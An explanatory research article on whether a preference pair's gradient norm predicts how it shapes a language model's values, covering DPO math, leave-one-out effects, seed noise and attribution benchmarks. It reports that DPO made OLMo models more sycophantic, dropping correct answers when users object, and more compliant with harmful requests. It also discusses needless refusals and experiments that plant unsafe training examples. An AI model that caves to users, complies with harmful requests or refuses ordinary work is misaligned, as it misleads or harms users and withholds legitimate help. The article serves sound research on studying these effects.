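# Does the size of an example's gradient predict which feedback shapes a language model's values?

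## What does it mean for one piece of feedback to shape a model's values?

Developers first train a large language model on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) to predict the next token. They then turn it into an assistant through a shorter series of steps called post-training. For OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, post-training has three stages in a common order (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*): supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates given responses; preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between two responses; and reinforcement learning, largely on tasks whose answers a program can check.

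Most of the feedback discussed below enters at the comparison stage, as preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Early collections relied on people. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked with a model and picked the more helpful response at each turn or, in a separate set of conversations, the more harmful one. Models now do much of this work. No person judged OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that nearly half of them simply take the chosen response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family, and that GPT-4.1 judged most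 of the rest.

Some of those pairs change how the finished model behaves, and many probably change very little. Researchers would like a number that separates the two groups and takes little compute to calculate for each pair. The size of the pair's gradient is an obvious candidate.

### One pair, two routes

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, summarises several real preference pairs from the training data of OLMo 2, the previous generation of OLMo. In one pair, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. The chosen response is the poem, and the rejected one declines on the grounds that mocking anyone for their appearance is disrespectful. In another pair from the same dataset, a user asks for elaborate insults as part of a fantasy scenario, and the refusal is chosen over the response that supplies them.

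The older way to train a model on such a pair uses a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applies this method to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Forty contractors supplied the human data, including rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned to predict those rankings. The standard assumption is that a labeller prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on the poem pair therefore widens the gap between the poem's score and the refusal's.

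During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the language model writes new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. On this route the language model never trains on the poem pair itself, so the pair affects the model's behaviour only by changing the scores of other responses.

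The reward model and the language model are updated in the same basic way. A loss, written ℓ(θ; d), is a number that is high when a network with parameters θ does badly on example d. The per-example gradient, g = ∇ℓ(θ; d), is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A parameter update takes a small step against the gradient, θ ← θ − ηg, where the learning rate η scales the step. Real optimisers rescale this step and average over a batch of examples before taking it. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) re-ran the preference stage of a small OLMo 2 model, for which the published recipe specified 2,955 updates, each using 128 pairs.

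The newer route does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model on the pair itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives each pair the loss

ℓ = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ].

Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage. The reward margin Δ measures how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The positive constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference model. With a large β, a small move produces a large margin and a low loss, so there is less to gain from moving further.

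At the first step the model and the reference model are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. If training later doubles the probability of the poem and halves that of the refusal, then with β = 0.1, Δ rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the relative shift counts. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that the probability of the chosen response can therefore fall during DPO while the loss improves, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor. OLMo 3 uses a variant that divides the log-probabilities by response length and sets β to 5, so its values of Δ are not directly comparable with those from the original formula.

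### Values and answer quality

"Values" here means stable tendencies in what a model says and does when a response calls for a judgement about what matters. This definition describes behaviour and leaves open what, if anything, the model cares about. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition in *Values in the Wild*, a study of several hundred thousand conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. They counted as a value any normative consideration that seemed to influence an answer to a subjective question, judging only by the visible response.

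One way to measure a value is to count refusals or to calculate the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Goodfire sampled 100 responses to each of 120 prompts and had GPT-5-mini score them for harm. The result depends on the kind of prompt tested. The DPO-trained version of OLMo 2 often complied with a harmful request if the prompt also included a formatting instruction, such as a fifty-word limit. It refused without the instruction, so a test that used only plain requests would have made the model look safe.

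Another way to measure a model's values is to test it on queries where two values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used models to write more than 410,000 such queries. In one, a user who meets the board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, so following the instruction conflicts with the good of the business. They tested twelve commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each query, a model wrote a rubric of possible answering strategies, from strongly favouring a value (6) to strongly opposing it (0), and then matched the tested models' answers to it. At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of 300,000 scenarios, so the method does detect differences, but both the rubric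 and the scoring depend on a model's interpretation of the values.

General answer quality is different from values. It covers whether the model gets a sum right, follows an instruction, or wins when a judge compares its answer with a rival's. Most papers on selecting preference data measure this kind of quality. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports win rates, and Dutulescu and colleagues report results on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Without further evidence, these results can't be assumed to hold for values, because answer quality can improve while values get worse, or the reverse. In Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, DPO on the public OLMo 3 preference data raised benchmark scores but also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.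 A selection method could therefore score very well on the benchmarks while keeping the pairs that make the model less likely to refuse such requests.

Some datasets label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 166,800 comparisons on prompts that mostly invite harm, and many have one label for the more helpful response and another for the less harmful one. A response that complies with a dangerous request can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness. When a dataset has only one label per pair, someone has already resolved that conflict, and the label doesn't record how.

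### Push, effect and worth

Words like "influential" and "valuable" can mean that an example changes the model's parameters a lot, that it changes a given behaviour a lot, or that it changes that behaviour for the better.

The gradient norm, the length of the vector g, measures only the push. If the labels of the poem pair are swapped, so that the refusal becomes the chosen response, the gradient at the first step of DPO keeps exactly the same length but points the opposite way. Blank and colleagues made this swap on a large scale, using the OLMo 3 pairs that match a large model's response with a small model's. They tracked sycophantic agreement, which is how often a model drops a correct answer once the user objects. The rate was about 12% before DPO, 35% after training with the original labels, and 0.6% after training with the reversed labels. Both runs used the same prompts and responses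 and had the same gradient norms at the start.

How far training moves a model's weights is a poor guide to how much its output changes, even for whole training stages. A small movement in the right direction can change the output more than a large one. Shiromani found that SFT moved OLMo 3's weights by about 15% of their norm, whereas the DPO stages of several open models moved theirs by roughly 0.1% or less. But the DPO changes altered next-token predictions about 400 to 23,000 times as much as random changes of the same size, compared with about five times for SFT. Shiromani measured predictions on ordinary text, not values or the effects of single examples.

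The second question is about an example's causal effect, which is the change in a behaviour when someone removes, relabels or adds the example and retrains the model. This effect depends on both the behaviour and the model. The poem pair might make a model more willing to mock people without changing its arithmetic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of individual pairs on held-out preferences and found that a pair that helps one model may harm another.

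An example's effect also depends on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from survey questions on which the majorities of two demographic groups disagree, and varied the share of each group's opinions. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B that leaned, to varying degrees, towards Democratic or Republican answers. More SFT on a roughly balanced set brought every version back to the middle. DPO on a balanced set left each version close to where it had started, and an extreme lean shifted only when the opposing side's opinions made up a clear majority of the data. A claim about an example's effect is incomplete unless it names the model, the method and the behaviour.

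An effect may also come from the dataset as a whole more than from any one pair. Over OLMo 3's full DPO stage, sycophantic agreement rose from 12% to 32%. Blank and colleagues searched the data for pairs in which the chosen response gives way to a mistaken user. They found only eleven pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and in those both responses legitimately did as the user asked.

Neither gradients nor refusal rates measure whether a change in a model is good. For example, one of the OLMo 2 pairs that Goodfire lists contains a request for a sarcastic review of a children's television show, with a refusal as the chosen response. Training on that pair would presumably make refusals more common. That would count as progress if refusals were simply tallied, but most people would call it a nuisance. The standard for a good change usually comes from whoever wrote the labels or the test.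 Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### The price of a direct answer

Reading the data is the most natural way to find out what it teaches. At a minute per pair, one person would need more than two working years to read OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs, and the sycophancy case suggests that they could still miss the problem.

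Retraining without each pair in turn would be more direct, but it is infeasible at this scale. If one DPO run took only ten GPU-hours, a run for each of OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs would take 2.6 million GPU-hours in total. By comparison, OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, from the first token of training to the final evaluation, according to Ettinger and colleagues. That is at most 1.4 million GPU-hours.

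Gradient-based estimates avoid the retraining but still take compute. Goodfire put the compute needed to rank OLMo 2's 378,000 pairs with a gradient-based method at 128 GPU-hours. Zhang, Wang and colleagues spent about ten hours comparing the gradients of only 5,000 training pairs with those of a validation set, on a model of about one billion parameters. Scoring the same pairs by loss and reward margin, which requires running the model but not computing gradients, took five minutes.

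## How can the effect of a single training example be measured?

The most direct measure of what one preference pair does is its leave-one-out effect. Train a model on the whole dataset D, train another on the same data without pair d, and subtract:

LOO(d) = v(θ_D) − v(θ_{D∖d}).

Here θ_D denotes the parameters that training on D produces, and v is a measure of the behaviour under study, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model refuses. If v is the refusal rate, a positive value means that the pair made refusals more common. Zhang and colleagues point out that measuring every pair in a dataset of N this way takes N + 1 training runs. Even a laboratory that did the two runs needed to test one pair would learn almost nothing from them.

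### One pair against the noise

As an illustration, if the 378,000 OLMo 2 pairs that Goodfire ranked moved a refusal rate by 50 percentage points in total, an equal share would be 50/378,000, or about 0.00013 points per pair. Goodfire's test samples 100 responses to each of 120 prompts, or 12,000 responses per model. If the true refusal rate is near 50% and the responses are independent, the measured rate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 12,000), or about 0.46 points, which is roughly 3,450 times the effect of one pair. An evaluator would need over a trillion responses from each of two models to reduce the standard error of the difference between their rates to half that effect.

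The responses are not fully independent, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. If a model always treated a given prompt the same way, 12,000 responses would give no more information about harmful requests in general than 120 would, and the standard error would be 4.6 points. Using the same prompts for both models recovers some of the lost precision. Scoring also adds error. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 5 to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, flipped between refusal and compliance across repeated runs, even when the model always chose its most probable next token. For one model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 flips.

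More sampling shrinks these errors but doesn't reduce variation between training runs. Each run has a random seed, a number that fixes choices such as the order of the pairs, and two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran DPO with 60,000 general-purpose pairs on versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and measured how much its refusal of harmful requests fell. In the version last trained on ordinary web text, refusal fell by an average of 32.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three seeds. On single test sets, the standard deviation was as high as 1.5 points. Divided equally among the pairs, the drop is about 0.0005 points per pair. Detecting an effect that small against a seed variation of 0.8 points would take about 18 million runs with the pair and as many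 without it.

Supervised fine-tuning can be even noisier. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on ordinary instruction data five times, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. The amount of noise also depends on what is measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds of the same Qwen3-8B training recipes and found that rates of harmful responses differed by at most 2.3 points, but rates of needless refusal differed by up to 8.

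Some pairs surely have larger effects than others. But even if only 1,000 of the 378,000 pairs produced the whole 50-point change, each would account for 0.05 points on average, still far too little to detect. The effects of single pairs would begin to be detectable only if a few dozen pairs produced the whole change.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the effects of single examples in image classifiers small enough to retrain many times. They trained ten networks with each image and ten without it, kept five late checkpoints of each, and tested whether the image's effect stood out from the variation among them. They counted an effect as detectable if its p-value was below 0.05. With 500 training photographs and a new random initialisation for every run, the average p-value was 0.69. When every run started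 from the same parameters and only the order of the data varied, the average was 0.49. On an easier task with 150 handwritten digits, fixing the starting parameters lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.025.

Preference training resembles the fixed-start setting, since every run begins from the same SFT checkpoint. But when Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network on the same digits, the average p-value rose to 0.79, even with the starting point fixed. A few training images still had effects that stood out in most experiments.

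Fixing the seed as well keeps every random choice the same, so any difference in output comes from the data. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this single-model attribution. It measures a pair's effect in one particular run, but a developer deciding whether to keep the pair for the next model needs the average effect over runs, which might not even have the same sign.

An average over training runs can miss an example's effect on how much those runs differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models. In a toy regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. If preference data behave similarly, some pairs could make an occasional run much less safe without changing the average refusal rate.

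### Changing many examples at once

Researchers cannot measure the effect of a single example, so they change groups of examples instead. In the most common test, the experimenter ranks all the examples by some score, deletes the top n, retrains from the same checkpoint, and compares the result with a run that lost n random examples. The random deletion is needed because a smaller dataset usually means fewer updates and so a weaker training stage. In the 50-point illustration, deleting 30,000 random pairs would undo about 4 points, so only a larger change would be evidence for the ranking.

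The same arithmetic limits how small the group can be. If every pair had the same effect, about 15,000 would have to be removed to move the refusal rate by 2 points. A test that removes a few hundred pairs can succeed only if the ranking has found pairs with effects far above the average.

If removing a group of pairs changes the behaviour, the group as a whole contributed to it. The test doesn't show which pairs mattered, since 2,000 of 30,000 could account for the whole effect. It also doesn't show whether a simpler rule for choosing pairs would have worked as well. If the top-ranked pairs are mostly long, or mostly from one source, the experimenter should also remove random pairs of similar length or origin for comparison. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the remaining data may teach the same thing.

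Training only on the group is a different test. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 preference pairs into thirds by estimated influence and continued DPO on each third alone. This shows what a group can teach by itself, but not what it adds to the rest of the data. A few hundred pairs might be enough to teach refusal but unnecessary in a dataset full of similar ones.

Swapping the chosen and rejected labels is possible only with preference data. It leaves the prompts, responses and dataset size unchanged, and it is a stronger intervention than deletion because it reverses an example's push on the model instead of just removing it. A swap would change the behaviour twice as much as a deletion if effects were linear, but they are not. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, sycophantic agreement fell only about half as much as the original labels had raised it. By then the rate was almost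 zero and could hardly fall further. A swap shows that the labels on a group can steer a behaviour, but it is a poor guide to how much the original labels contributed.

Experimenters can also add a group of examples to data that lack it, or restore a group they had deleted. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary chats, with and without a small set of unsafe examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding 66 unsafe examples raised the attack success rate on related prompts from 62% to 86%. That is more than a third of a percentage point per example, thousands of times the equal share in the calculation above, so a small group can have a large effect. The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because all the rates for this test are multiples of 2%, which suggests ten prompts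 with five responses each, and the results were averaged over repeated sampling, not repeated training. The same 66 examples might also have less effect in a mixture that already contained many refusals.

### Predicting the outcome of random subsets

The tests above check only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, checks all the scores together. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) sets out the procedure:

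1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (often half the data).
2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds, and average the outcome of interest.
3. Predict each subset's outcome by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual outcome, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they do no better than a random order. Evaluators usually average the score over many test questions. The procedure takes M × R training runs, so it suits small models.

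Seed noise pulls the score towards zero even when the predictions are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write λ for the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For the ordinary correlation coefficient, which the rank correlation follows closely, they derive

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

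Their estimates of λ were 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, 0.19 for the language model BERT fine-tuned on a classification task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A flawless method would therefore score only about 0.48 on the image task with one run per subset, and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues had 12,000 training runs for that task alone. They also showed that two runs per subset are enough to estimate the seed noise and correct for it. This correction reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

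For a safety behaviour after DPO, λ could easily be at the high end. Suppose the effects of the 378,000 pairs add up, and their standard deviation is ten times the equal share, or about 0.0013 points. The effects of random halves of the data would then differ by about 0.4 points. Lu and colleagues found twice that much variation between seeds in their smaller DPO experiment, which would put λ near 4.

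The sum in step 3 is also an assumption. LDS treats a subset's influence as the total of its members' scores, as *Daunce* (2025) states. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a counterexample with four groups of training data. The behaviour appears when the data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Deleting any one group changes nothing, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Deleting groups 1 and 2 together removes the behaviour, but deleting groups 1 and 3 does not. All four groups play the same role, so any method that treats them alike gives them equal scores. The summed scores are then the same for both deletions, even though the effects differ.

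A good LDS therefore shows only that additive scores help predict what happens with random subsets of a given size. Deleting the highest-scoring examples is a much more lopsided change, and scores that work for random halves may fail to predict its effect.

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Papers on finding influential data rarely measure the same thing, and some of their evidence provides little information about causal effects. The weakest kind is agreement with another estimate, because two estimates can agree by sharing the same error. Zhang and colleagues, for example, supported two scores that take little compute partly by showing that they correlate with a gradient-based influence estimate. In a digit experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, several gradient-based estimates correlated strongly with one another, but none of their average values correlated with the leave-one-out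 effects measured by retraining.

Recovering planted data is a better test, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In one of DATE-LM's three tasks, a method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among the 10,000 chats. A perfect ranking scores 1. A method that compares the model's internal representations scored 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B, but its score fell to 0.59 when Jiao and colleagues added about a hundred refusals of similar harmful requests. Gradient-based methods also scored lower, while WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Much of the earlier success evidently came from recognising the topic or style of the unsafe examples. Confusing refusals with compliance is a serious error, because training on one should have roughly the opposite effect to training on the other.

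Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, planted invented facts in a model's training data, so they knew which documents could have taught it each fact. They varied how many documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents, and with fifty it found under 10%. Preference datasets are probably closer to the fifty-document case, with many pairs teaching much the same thing.

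A method can find the planted examples without finding the ones with the largest effect. Jiao and colleagues ran an existing fact-tracing test in which a keyword search placed 87% of the supporting examples in its top fifty, compared with 4% for LESS, a method that compares gradients. But deleting LESS's top ten examples and retraining lowered accuracy more. The model gave the correct fact 29% of the time, compared with 39% when the keyword search's top ten were deleted. Planted examples are also easy to spot, unlike whatever made OLMo 3 more sycophantic.

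Higher benchmark scores after data selection are stronger evidence that a selection rule changes the model than results on planted data, because they involve retraining. But the usual benchmarks measure answer quality rather than values, and the gains are often small. In DATE-LM's data-selection task, each method chooses 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning. Models trained on three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the best selection method scored 62.4. Since the random selections differed by as much as 1.5 points, beating just one of them by one point is very weak evidence that a method works.

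*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution methods should be judged by their use in decisions about training, which is reasonable for someone building a dataset. It also argues that the examples that most influenced a model need not be the best ones to show it next. A selection rule can therefore work well without identifying what shaped the existing model, so a benchmark gain can't settle which feedback shaped its values. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats these questions separately, with different tests for deletion, recovery of a planted backdoor and training on a selected subset.

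The best evidence is a change in safety behaviour after retraining, but even this can mislead when the experiment is small. For each of four methods, Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples it rated most unsafe and retrained the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, deleting LESS's choices lowered the attack success rate on one set of prompts from 60% to 55%. The rate rose to 74% after they deleted the examples chosen by the representation-based method, which had found the planted examples almost perfectly. Removing unsafe examples is unlikely to have made the model less safe, so the 14-point rise may be mostly noise. They did not delete 30 random examples for comparison, which would have helped to show how much of the rise was noise. Yu and colleagues tested their method on real facts more carefully, averaging every deletion result over eight retraining seeds and reporting the error. A claim about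 which pairs shape refusal needs at least that, along with a random deletion of equal size and enough prompts to measure the difference.

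## What does the size of a gradient say about an example, and what does it leave out?

A developer can calculate a preference pair's gradient norm without retraining anything. For DPO, a short derivation shows what goes into the number. The loss is −log σ(Δ), and its slope with respect to the reward margin Δ is −σ(−Δ). The reference model is frozen, so Δ changes only through the two log-probabilities under the model in training. Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_l for the gradient of the rejected response's (w and l stand for winner and loser). Then ∇Δ = β(g_w − g_l), and the chain rule gives the formula in Rafailov and colleagues:

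∇ℓ = −β σ(−Δ) (g_w − g_l).

The gradient norm is therefore

‖∇ℓ‖ = β × σ(−Δ) × ‖g_w − g_l‖.

Since β is the same for every pair, only two factors can make the gradient larger for one pair than for another. The weight σ(−Δ) lies between 0 and 1, and is high when training has moved the model towards the rejected response. The difference term ‖g_w − g_l‖ depends on how the two responses relate to the model's parameters.

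| Reward margin Δ | Weight σ(−Δ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 2.127 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.127 |

All three columns carry the same information, because the weight equals 1 − e^(−loss). Ranking pairs by loss, by weight or by lowest margin gives the same order, and none of these rankings reflects the difference term. The weight starts at 0.5, so it can at most double during training, but it can shrink almost to zero. When one pair's gradient norm is many times another's early in DPO, most of the gap must come from the difference term.

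### The first step, and swapped labels

Every pair starts DPO with Δ = 0, so loss and margin can't rank pairs until the model has had some training. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compared such scores at checkpoints taken after one and two epochs (full passes through the data). The gradient norm varies between pairs even at the first step, but only through ‖g_w − g_l‖.

Swapping a pair's labels exchanges g_w and g_l in the formula, which reverses the pair's gradient at this step but leaves its norm unchanged. For a small enough step of plain gradient descent, the two versions of the pair have equal and opposite effects on every measurable behaviour, but ranking by norm at the start of training can't distinguish them.

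As training goes on, swapping a pair's labels starts to change the norm. If Δ has reached 2 for a pair, swapping its labels would change Δ to −2, raise the weight from 0.119 to 0.881, and make the norm 7.4 times as large. So a large norm late in training can indicate that a label conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data, but not whether the label or the rest of the data is right. In a dataset that mostly rewards compliance with harmful requests, the conflicting pairs would be the ones that reward refusal.

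### What makes the difference term large

The squared difference term expands to

‖g_w − g_l‖² = ‖g_w‖² + ‖g_l‖² − 2⟨g_w, g_l⟩,

where the inner product ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when both are long and point in similar directions. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, proved for simplified models that it grows as the two responses share more tokens, and found support for this in experiments. Two nearly identical responses therefore have gradients that mostly cancel, and the pair gets a small norm even if the one word that differs is the one that matters.

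Reward models have the same problem. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the reward model's gradient into a prediction error, which corresponds to the weight above, and a term that depends on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two responses. In the final scoring layer, the gradient norm is exactly the error times this distance. For the rest of the network they derived only an upper bound, but in their measurements the norm also rose steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same error.

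They then compared kinds of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Reasoning pairs, such as a correct program beside one with a single logical error, had the smallest average norms and the closest representations. Safety pairs, where one response refuses and the other complies, had representations much farther apart. A ranking by norm would thus tend to put safety pairs above reasoning pairs. Someone searching for the feedback that shapes values could not tell from this ranking which response the feedback favors, because a refusal and a compliant answer are far apart whichever one is labeled "chosen".

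Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of removing this part of the gradient's size. They divided each pair's loss by its representation distance and trained two small reward models on each of two sets of 80,000 pairs. This improved the reward models across both sets, with gains of over 5% on reasoning pairs. These results measure general accuracy, but they come from retraining, and they suggest that the raw norm gives some pairs too much influence.

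Two pairs can also have the same gradient norm but different effects on their own responses. According to Yuan and colleagues, a small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ and the rejected response's in proportion to ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖², where g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. If one pair has ‖g_w‖² = 5, ‖g_l‖² = 5 and an inner product of 0, the chosen response's log-probability rises by 5 units and the rejected response's falls by 5. If another has ‖g_w‖² = 9, ‖g_l‖² = 25 and an inner product of 12, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 3 units and the rejected response's falls by 13. Both pairs have ‖g_w − g_l‖² = 10, and at the first step they have the same loss, the same gradient norm and the same increase in margin.

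If the chosen response is a refusal, the second pair makes that refusal less likely. Both responses lose probability to other responses that the pair contains no direct information about. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient is often longer than the chosen response's, so both responses often become less likely. When the chosen response's gradient is much longer, both can become more likely, even if the rejected response is unsafe.

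### A ceiling without a sign

The effect of a pair on some other behaviour depends on direction as well as size. Let h be the target gradient, the gradient of a loss that is low when the model shows the behaviour, such as the loss on a set of refusals. A training step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg. To a first approximation it lowers the target loss by

η⟨h, g⟩ = η × ‖g‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(h, g).

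The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) starts from this formula, which earlier work had used to find mislabelled data, and sums it over the epochs of a training run. Zhang and colleagues obtain the same product for a DPO pair, with β σ(−Δ)(g_w − g_l) as the training term. Full influence functions also adjust one of the gradients for the curvature of the loss.

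Three invented examples show what the gradient norm does not measure. They use a target norm of 1 and omit the learning rate because it multiplies every row equally.

| Gradient norm | Cosine with target | First-order influence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | −0.2 | −2 |

The example with norm 2 promotes the behaviour six times as strongly as the first example with norm 10. The other example with norm 10 has the largest effect, but it works against the behaviour. In a ranking by norm, the examples with the smallest and largest effects tie for first place.

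Because a cosine never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the norm limits how much one step can change the target. A small norm is therefore more informative than a large one. A pair with a norm near zero can barely change any behaviour in that step, while a pair with a large norm might change the target a lot, leave it unchanged, or make it worse. But this limit applies only to one pair in one step. Thousands of pairs that each push weakly in the same direction can together change a model more than a few that push strongly in different directions.

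How far a pair's influence falls below its ceiling depends on the cosine between its gradient and the target's. Two random directions in a space of a billion parameters have a typical cosine of about 0.00003, so a pair unrelated to the target could fall short of its ceiling by a factor of tens of thousands. Gradients from real text are not random, though, and have a good deal in common. Xia and colleagues plotted the similarity between supervised fine-tuning examples and three target tasks. Similarity was highest for a small group of examples, then dropped sharply before a long, smooth decline. For two of the tasks, some examples had negative similarity. The researchers read the most negative ones and found no pattern that would explain them, so a person reading high-norm examples might not be able to tell whether their similarity to the target is positive or negative.

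The norm directly predicts how much a small step on an example lowers that example's own loss. The drop is about η‖g‖², because a gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself. A large norm therefore means the model can fit that example quickly. The norm would predict a change in refusals or flattery only if the examples' cosines with the gradient for that behavior were positive and roughly equal, or rose with the norm, and neither condition follows from the formula.

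### From the raw gradient to the real update

The raw norm only approximates how strongly an example pushes on the model, partly because it depends on response length. The effect of length can reverse between training stages. Supervised fine-tuning usually averages the loss over the tokens of a response. If each token's gradient is a shared part plus independent noise, the noise averages out in long responses, so their gradients are smaller. Xia and colleagues found this pattern across several datasets. When they selected training data by the inner product, which includes the norm, the chosen examples were between a tenth and a fifth as long as random ones. The resulting model scored 37.4 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 38.9 for random selection. Selecting by the cosine, which discards the norm, raised the score to 41.5.

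They think this problem arises because some tokens in a response help and others don't, not because the influence formula is flawed, and that a method that could choose individual tokens would avoid it. Until such a method exists, they leave the norm out. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses the same cosine scores when it compares selection methods.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that standard DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens without averaging. Longer responses therefore contribute more to g_w and g_l. If token gradients were independent and of equal size, a response four times as long as another would have twice its gradient norm under summing and half under averaging. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference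 Optimization*, also include maximum response length as a factor in their upper bound on a prompt's DPO gradient. But Δ is a sum over tokens too, so a long chosen response can quickly build up a large Δ, which lowers the weight. This makes the net effect of length later in training hard to predict.

Variants of DPO that divide by length, like the one used to train OLMo 3, average over tokens instead of summing. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, also averages, so each token of a long response counts for less. High-gradient examples may therefore be mostly short in supervised fine-tuning and mostly long in standard DPO. Any study that fine-tunes a model on high-gradient data needs a comparison group of examples of the same length.

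The optimiser also affects how far an example moves the parameters. Most developers train language models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v), and moves the parameter by roughly −η m/√v. If every gradient in a run were ten times as large, Adam would take almost exactly the same steps. An example's effect therefore depends on how large its gradient is compared with the gradients each parameter usually receives.

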